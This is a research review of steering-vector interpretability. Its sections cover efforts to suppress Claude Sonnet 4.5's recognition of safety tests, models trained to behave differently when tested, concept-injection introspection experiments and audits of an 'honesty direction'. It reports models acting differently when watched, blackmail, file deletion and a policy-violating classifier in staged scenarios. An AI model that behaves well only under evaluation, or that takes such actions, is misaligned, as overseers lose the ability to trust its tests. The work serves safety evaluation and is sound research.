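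A vector may also represent more than its label describes. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that some vectors combine test recognition with ethical behaviour, because neither the prompts nor the features refer to right and wrong. This is debatable for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes the model more likely to write "fraud" as well as "fake" and "suspicious". Several of the scenarios involve falsified records or hidden payments, so suppressing the feature might weaken the model's recognition of fraud as well as its recognition of a staged scene.

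An example from the audits counts partly against this. With the feature suppressed, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was explicitly violating the policy, so it clearly still recognized the rule. The fictional-scenario vector, which has no obvious connection with fraud, also had some of the strongest effects. The vectors seem to affect something that restrains the model in staged scenarios, and recognition of the staging is the best single candidate.

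### A model trained to behave differently in tests

Nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 would have done if it had taken the scenarios to be real, so the steered behaviour can't be checked against a correct answer. In a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, Hua and colleagues created a case where the correct answer is known. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, Hua's team trained a model to add type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. The model also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering it toward deployment made it add type hints less often.

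This setup answers the objection about hidden ethical content better than anything in the system card, because the vectors come from prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", which have nothing to do with type hints. It also separates the model's behaviour from its remarks about being tested, since a type hint isn't such a remark. Montoya and colleagues later used the same setup to find responses in which the model wrote type hints without mentioning a test.

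The result shows that steering can uncover test-dependent behaviour that researchers already know exists, but not that an increase in bad behaviour under steering always reveals such dependence. Hua and colleagues knew the model's deployment behaviour, so they could tell a return to it from a malfunction. Anthropic had to interpret file deletion as Sonnet 4.5's more natural behaviour. The dependence in Hua and colleagues' model was also simple and deliberately trained in, so it may be easier to control with a single direction than whatever Sonnet 4.5 learned.

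Donnelly and colleagues built a harder case. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. These described a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep using the symbol. The symbol is meant to show whether the model recognised each prompt as a test.

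They tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten probes and two other kinds of tool, all built on the original model. None worked reliably. One of the probe directions, which came from Hua and colleagues, was the most effective direction for steering the new model. So a direction may change test-dependent behaviour without reliably indicating whether the model has recognised a particular test.

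The symbol is an imperfect label, though. It appeared on 99.7% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark and on 14.8% of real user conversations, but on only 0.2% of scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test. Even when the instructions stated that the interaction was a test, the rate in those scenarios rose only to 0.4%. The trained model mainly recognises exam questions, so the probes' failure may not generalise to a model that recognises staged emails.

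### Later models and the critics

After Anthropic stopped training on prompts that resembled the honeypots, it repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. Steering again reduced remarks about tests but now had little effect on misaligned actions. The new model may have relied less on recognising tests, or the vectors may have come to affect only what it said about tests. Together, the two results show that a fall in such remarks isn't enough to show that behaviour depends on test recognition.

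Anthropic chose not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results for three staged scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and financial crimes. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, it explains that the model often identified the tests, probably also recognised them when it didn't say so, and couldn't be trusted to behave the same way in real situations. Anthropic reports that the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 made many more remarks about tests than earlier models did. Its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but the effects on behaviour were modest.

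Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently, couldn't rule out test recognition as a partial cause of the model's low deception rates. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognition isn't the main cause of the better results. The model also improved on tests whose situations could easily occur in real use, so it can't identify them as tests. This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on the steering vectors.

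Anthropic takes a position between these, concluding that recognition explains part of the improvement but that the final model under steering never did worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The second part of this conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a different vector or a stronger combination might have suppressed recognition more. The same experiment might also give different results on other models. According to Donnelly and colleagues, when Abdelnabi and Salem steered test awareness in other models, the effects on safety-related behaviour varied in both direction and size.

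### Asking a model about an injected thought

The other study, Lindsey's (2025) *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses steering to test whether models can *introspect*. Lindsey defines this as describing an internal state accurately, because of that state, and without working it out from their own earlier words. Researchers usually can't check a model's claim that it is thinking about the sea, but they can compare the claim with a known internal state if they have just added a vector for the sea to the model's activations. Lindsey calls this method *concept injection*.

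To make the vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He added the vector at one layer from just before the question to the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly.

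Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought and named the right word in only about 20% of trials, even at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought. If the model had been guessing, it should have produced some false alarms and would seldom have named the right word.

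### What the test takes for granted

The scoring assumes that the "bread" vector carries the concept of bread. Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may carry other meanings too, and that it is hard to establish what a vector means to a model. Part of the difficulty is that the vector depends on which other words' average is subtracted. Suppose the activation for "bread" is (3, 2), where the first number tracks bread and the second tracks food in general. If the other words are mostly not foods and average (0, 0), the vector is (3, 2). If they are all foods and average (0, 2), it is (3, 0). A model injected with the first vector could truthfully report a thought about food, but the scoring would not count that as correct.

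A model's report of "bread" doesn't confirm the meaning of the vector. Lindsey chose this way of making vectors partly because strong steering with them makes models talk about the word, and naming the word is another instance of that effect. As he points out, once a model has noticed an injection, it isn't surprising that it goes on to talk about the concept. The noticing is more interesting, but a model could notice that something is unusual without the vector having the intended meaning.

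Vectors with no known meaning can trigger detection. When Lindsey added random vectors to Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. The vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiment. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. In both cases, the words the model named followed no pattern and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up but that the detection may have been real.

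### Explanations that don't need introspection

An injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by adding the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. He also changed the instructions to let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

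*Introspection or entropy?*, a replication with 14 open-weight models, raises a problem for the first control. It attributes the shifts between "yes" and "no" to how confident the model was before the injection. If steering halves the logit difference between "yes" and "no" on any question, a difference of −6 becomes −3, and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.25% to 4.7%. A difference of −20 becomes −10, and "yes" remains almost impossible. A control question with an obvious answer could therefore show no bias even though the same disturbance produces apparent detections on the less certain question about injected thoughts. The control needs questions on which the model starts out equally unsure.

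This explanation works best for small shifts in probability. It accounts less well for a model that often says yes, names the right word and never raises a false alarm. Researchers could also test the explanation by asking which of several sentences had received the injection, because a general push toward "yes" wouldn't favour the right sentence.

The model might also be detecting that something is odd without distinguishing its activations from its input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a third kind of trial in which they manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should report only the injections, whereas a model that detects any anomaly should also report the manipulated prompts. The three open-weight models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish injections from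 manipulated prompts.

Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect an injection without being able to identify what was injected, and that they tend to guess common words such as "apple". This is consistent with Lindsey's results for random vectors. It also makes a model's reports less useful for interpreting steering vectors, because a detection may carry no information about the vector's content.

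The broadest replication is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published on December 4, 2026. Shiller reproduced the main experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much several alternatives to introspection could explain. He also examined how models' accurate answers relate to the denials they produce because they have learned that an AI has no mental states. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

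Shiller argues that because open models show similar effects that have simpler explanations, it is now up to the researchers with access to closed models to show that theirs are different. He doesn't claim to have refuted Lindsey, since the models most likely to introspect are closed and outsiders can't inject vectors into them. This burden of proof is reasonable, but for now nobody outside the companies can settle the question for those models.

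### The case for introspection

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on asking the model about injected thoughts. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called the answer an accident. When he added the "bread" vector to the activations before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector afterwards, during the question, had no similar effect.

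A general push toward "yes" can't easily explain why the timing matters. The experiment suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether an answer was its own. But it might do this without representing an intention. If the vector acts like a mention of bread, it makes "bread" a more plausible response to the sentence, and the model may accept it as its own for that reason. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence correctly, so the vector had at least not overwritten the text.

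Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights could detect an injected concept internally without reporting it. They injected the concept into an earlier part of the conversation and removed the vector before asking about it, so steering couldn't act directly on the answer. The model normally denied any injection, but its intermediate layers, when read as if they were the output, showed a clear signal of detection, which weakened in the last layers. Giving the model an accurate account of how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

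The small rise in false alarms is the strongest part of the result, because an instruction that only encouraged the model to say yes would have raised false alarms along with correct detections. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* also reports that vague or incorrect explanations, including poetic ones about resonance and echoes, produced similar shifts. So the explanation seems to make the model more willing to report a signal that is already there, and probably doesn't teach it how to examine itself.

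In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found moderate detection rates without false alarms over a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as a post-trained assistant. Singh and colleagues describe their main finding as an anomaly-detecting circuit spread over many parts of Gemma 3 27B. A learned vector could raise reports of detection by about 75% while leaving most of that circuit's activity unchanged, so detecting an injection and reporting it seem to be partly separate.

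The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Lindsey himself suggests that the models may detect departures from expected activity, and says he hasn't directly shown that they represent their own thoughts as thoughts. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a process that monitors another, separate process, and argue that no behavioural test alone can demonstrate it. It is fair to say that some models have information about disturbances to their own activations and can sometimes report it, but whether they represent that information as being about themselves remains open.

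### Models that learn to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to detect and name injected concepts, which Opus 4.1 did only occasionally. They used 500 concepts for training and tested the models on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. It had no false alarms when nothing was injected. Two of the seven did much worse, detecting 50% and 43% of injections.

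They predicted beforehand how easily an ideal detector could notice a vector v added at strength α:

SNR = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the size of the push with the ordinary variation of activations, which the matrix Σ describes. If activations normally vary with a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.2 along another, a push of length 1 has a ratio of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. A vector of a given length therefore stands out more in a direction where activations vary little. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose sharply with strength, as the formula predicts, from almost zero at strengths below 1 to more than 90% at a strength of 2.

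The trained models didn't simply learn to notice anything unusual. Gemma rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length, although its training had included random vectors as examples to reject. Detection of other concept vectors depended on how closely they aligned with the kind used in training:

| How the vector was made | Cosine with the CAA vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
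| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random | 0.00 | 0% |

Opus 4.1, by contrast, sometimes detected random vectors. Training seems to have produced a narrower ability than the one Lindsey studied, so the trained model's success isn't evidence that models without this training introspect.

Rivera and Africa also traced injected vectors through Gemma's layers. Vectors for different concepts pointed in quite different directions at the layer where they were added. By the last layer, the resulting changes had turned toward a common direction, with an average cosine of about 0.75. When the researchers predicted this final change and added it directly at the last layer, the model was as likely to report steering as after a normal injection. The untrained model already transformed the vectors in a similar way, but it hadn't connected the result with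 a report of steering.

Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. On factual questions, vectors for wrong answers succeeded 39.6% of the time in the trained Gemma and 14.1% in the original. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Even without steering, the training raised Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%.

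These results undermine a common assumption in steering experiments, that steering changes only the targeted concept. A model that detects the vector also has information that someone is interfering with it, and it could act on that information. This would be especially problematic in a safety test, because steering meant to hide the signs of a test could itself indicate to the model that it is being tested.

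A comparison with random directions wouldn't expose the problem. If a model detects concept vectors but not random ones, only the concept vectors can change its behaviour through detection. They would then pass the specificity test for a reason unrelated to the concepts they are supposed to represent.

There is no evidence that this happened with Sonnet 4.5. It mentioned tests less often under steering, and Rivera and Africa had to train their models to notice vectors. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, and only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected one. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found detection signals in a model that denied noticing anything, so a lack of remarks doesn't rule this out. Researchers with access to the activations could look for such a signal in each steered run and check whether the runs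 with the strongest signal account for the change in behaviour.

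## What researchers accept as sufficient evidence

Researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough to show that a steering vector represents a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, describes a common and fairly lenient standard that uses steering to test probes for causality. If pushing activations along a probe's direction consistently changes a behaviour, that counts as evidence that the representation influences it. But the push may be much larger than any change that ordinary text causes, or it may work through a dormant pathway. Some researchers therefore ask for more evidence, while others care mainly about whether the vector is useful.

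### Causal abstraction

To apply *causal abstraction*, researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be using and match each variable in it with part of the network. They then check whether editing that part changes the network's answer in the same way that editing the variable changes the algorithm's answer.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of pictures and judge whether both pairs have the same relation. The correct answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and no for two diamonds and a smiling and a frowning face, because only the first pair matches. One algorithm for the task sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ in the same way for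 the second pair, and answers yes if B₁ = B₂.

Suppose researchers think that a trained network stores B₂ in a certain part of a layer. They run it on the two diamonds and the mismatched faces, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer is no. Then they replace that part of the layer with its value from a run in which the second pair matched. In the algorithm, this changes B₂ to 1 and the answer to yes, so the network should also switch to yes. The share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. A perfect match requires, for every edit i,

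τ(network after edit i) = algorithm after edit ω(i)

where τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates edits to the network into edits to the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers also have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

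Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry the information, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. The first two conditions resemble the representation and use claims, but the third adds a useful test. If the network mistakes two different faces for a match, the part that stores B₂ should have the value for a match, and that value should lead to the wrong answer. For a steering vector, unsteered activations along v should therefore predict the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

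The main limitation is that researchers need an algorithm to test. They can easily write one for pairs of pictures, but nobody has a comparable algorithm for sycophancy. Average accuracy can also obscure which inputs the algorithm fails on. A score of 80% might mean that swaps always work on four fifths of the inputs and never on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs by how well the swaps work, so researchers can limit their claim to the inputs where the algorithm fits almost perfectly.

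### Why causal abstraction can prove too much

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own units. In a network trained on the picture task, researchers found the algorithm only after rotating the coordinates of a layer. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. Meeting the standard would then not show which algorithm a network uses.

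Two of their assumptions show how this happens. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and set the algorithm's variables to the values they would have for that input. The second is that, at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it, so after a swap the map can select an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only converts the selected activation into an answer.

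Sutter and colleagues tested this on the kind of sentence Makelov and colleagues used, in which a model must identify whether Mary or John received the milk. They trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The maps reached 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. In the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

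Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They argue that even a very complicated map gives real control over the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they think such a map may explain very little, because a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new kinds of input. For example, a child who solves the picture task with the algorithm above and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed with pairs of arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as one with a price in a different currency.

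One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. But the maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights, so an ordinary split between training and test questions is too weak. The test questions have to differ from the training questions in something the map could have memorised. Repeating the search on a model with random weights would also show how much the search can achieve without anything learned in training.

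The theorem doesn't apply directly to adding a fixed vector, which is a much more restricted edit. The problem becomes more relevant as researchers give the search more freedom, for instance by optimising the vector or steering along a curve. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the search had supplied part of the solution.

### Structural constraints

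Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't single out one steering vector, and that the same problem applies to every intervention method that checks claims about representations only through a model's outputs. They want researchers to add structural constraints on the form of the representation, such as sparsity or independence. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is another reason to add structural constraints, since allowing only linear maps is one such constraint.

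The best objection to the linearity constraint is that models may not encode concepts linearly. A researcher who assumes that a concept has a single direction will usually find one, whether or not the model encodes the concept that way. Hewitt's vector with four different effects shows that researchers can't take linearity for granted. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. They lean toward the linear hypothesis because of their own results, but admit that they can't formally justify this.

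Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although some linear representations take several dimensions. This is weak evidence for linearity, because most of the researchers they cite looked only for linear structure. A better way to support a constraint such as linearity is to test a prediction that wasn't used to choose it. For example, if a model represents honesty with one direction across topics, a vector from medical questions should work on historical questions, and vice versa. If it doesn't, the constraint is probably wrong for that model, or the vectors reflect something specific to their topics.

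### The pragmatic position

Researchers can also judge a method by whether it helps with a real problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress empirically. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents this as work on *proxy tasks*, testable stand-ins for safety problems. One of the team's main examples is Anthropic's attempt to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it is being tested.

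Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

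For some uses, the pragmatic standard is enough. If a company wants its chatbot to flatter users less, it can measure flattery and side effects without knowing what the vector represents. The strongest objection to the standard is that other uses depend on what the vector represents. For example, steering Sonnet 4.5 during a test is evidence of how it behaves in real use only if the vectors make it less able to recognize the test, rather than disrupting it in some other way. Proxy tasks with known answers, such as Hua and colleagues' type-hint model, only partly answer this objection, because the model researchers want to study may be harder to steer.

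A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have planned the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's. That is a reason to keep funding basic research, but it doesn't change how much evidence a claim about a particular vector needs.

### Reading a vector without steering

Researchers can also use tools that translate a vector into text. A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbaliser that describes an activation in words and a reconstructor that tries to recover the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three Claude models and measured the share of the variance that the reconstructions explained:

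1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that everything in a description is true. For a text about Korean historical records, a natural language autoencoder named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details like this, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. These checks cover only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is computing are harder to check, and *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that even an implausible description can't be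 ruled out completely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made steering vectors by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end a rhyme with "rabbit", so they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version and steered with the difference. This worked about half the time, but it may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another test largely avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector did. The edit didn't supply an odd number, so this is good evidence that the description had captured something about the reward.

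De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction v. They scored each text x by

s(v, x) = the largest cosine between v and hₜ(x) over all tokens t

where hₜ(x) is the activation of the original, unsteered model at token t. Anyone with the model can check the score by running it on the text. A high score shows that the model can produce activations close to v without steering, which bears directly on the representation claim.

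Researchers tried both tools on steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. For each vector, a language model read eight texts and chose the vector's concept from ten descriptions, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table covers 334 mean-difference vectors for AxBench concepts and 119 optimised vectors for persona behaviours.

| Texts given to the judge | AxBench concepts | Persona behaviours |
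|---|---|---|
| Texts generated to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Closest matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Labelled examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The generated texts and the NLA descriptions did about equally well. But this test counts the judge's choice as correct when it matches the concept the researchers used to build the vector. If a sycophancy vector actually tracks warm phrasing, the generated texts will be warm, and the judge may still choose sycophancy because nothing else on the list fits better. An audit should therefore include likely confounds, such as warm phrasing, among the candidates.

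Generated texts can also miss some of what activates a direction. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied the method to features of a sparse autoencoder, it failed to activate about 11% of the features in eight attempts. The generated texts also tended to be similar to each other. Descriptions based on them matched only 38% of new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on web text.

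Agreement between the two tools would be very strong evidence if their errors were independent, because both would be wrong on only 0.3% of the AxBench vectors (0.042 × 0.072). If the NLA also failed on every vector that the generated texts got wrong, both would be wrong on 4.2%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't report how far the errors overlap, but there are good reasons to expect some overlap. Both tools start as copies of the model under study and take the same vector as input, including any confound in the pairs used to build it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also conjecture that some features are hard for every tool of this kind, because a single direction doesn't contain enough information about when the feature becomes active.

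Evidence from another source is more valuable. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then searched the training data and found examples that an NLA error could not have created, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

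### Auditing an "honesty direction"

Suppose a team has only the final weights of an open 8-billion-parameter model. It has built a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector v from pairs of honest and dishonest answers, and says that v is the model's "honesty direction".

The team first needs to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is honest if it gives the answer it takes to be true, even when that answer is wrong. To find out which answers those are, the team can ask factual questions several times under neutral instructions and keep the questions that get consistent answers, whether right or wrong. The team can then ask the same questions while giving the model a reason to lie, such as a sales target. This yields correct honest answers, honest mistakes and lies. If v tracks accuracy, honest mistakes will look similar to lies when measured along v.

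For the use claim, the team can borrow from causal abstraction and write a small algorithm. Let K be the answer that the model takes to be true, and let H be 1 if the model is being honest and 0 if it is lying:

answer = K if H = 1, and some other answer if H = 0

Suppose the model consistently says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but says Melbourne under pressure to lie. The team replaces the value along v in the lying run with the value from an honest run on another topic. If v carries H, the answer should change to Sydney, the model's honest but incorrect answer. A change to Canberra, the correct answer, would suggest that v is more closely related to accuracy.

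| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it | Wording that a pass would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then steer in both directions on new ones. Have people score free-form answers without knowing which were steered. | The rate of lying doesn't change as intended, or it falls only because the model refuses or writes nonsense. | "Adding v at this layer and strength reduced lying on these tasks." |
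| Specificity | Compare v with many random, principal-component and shuffled directions, matched for disturbance as in SteerCheck. Also compare it with vectors for accuracy, caution and politeness. | Unrelated directions, or a vector for one of the other concepts, reduce lying as much. | "v reduced lying more than these alternatives did at the same level of disturbance." |
| Representation | Without steering, measure activations along v on new topics and new kinds of lie. | v groups honest mistakes with lies, or works only on familiar topics. | "On these tasks, unsteered activations along v distinguish lies from honest answers, including mistaken ones." |
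| Use | Swap values along v between unsteered runs, remove and restore that component, and repeat with the answers relabelled. | Changes of natural size have no effect, or the answers follow the old labels or the facts instead of what the model takes to be true. | "Natural changes along v affect whether the model lies on these tasks." |
| Origin (**needs checkpoints**) | Give the same texts to checkpoints from before and after the proposed training stage, and compare the directions and their effects. | The same direction was already present and usable before that stage. | With final weights only, none. With checkpoints: "We first detected a usable direction between these two checkpoints." |

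The team can run the first four tests with the weights it has. It could also train an NLA on the model's activations and check whether its descriptions of v fit honesty better than accuracy, caution or politeness. That would somewhat support the representation claim, but it wouldn't replace the test on unsteered lies, because the NLA's descriptions would be based on the same possibly confounded vector.

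The results may well be mixed. For example, v might distinguish lies from honest mistakes when the prompt tells the model to lie, but not when the model lies to meet a sales target. If swapping values along v also affects only the instructed lies, the team has evidence of a direction for lying on instruction and should call it that. Even if v passes the tests for both kinds of lie, the team should call it "an honesty direction" instead of "the honesty direction", because another vector might pass them too.
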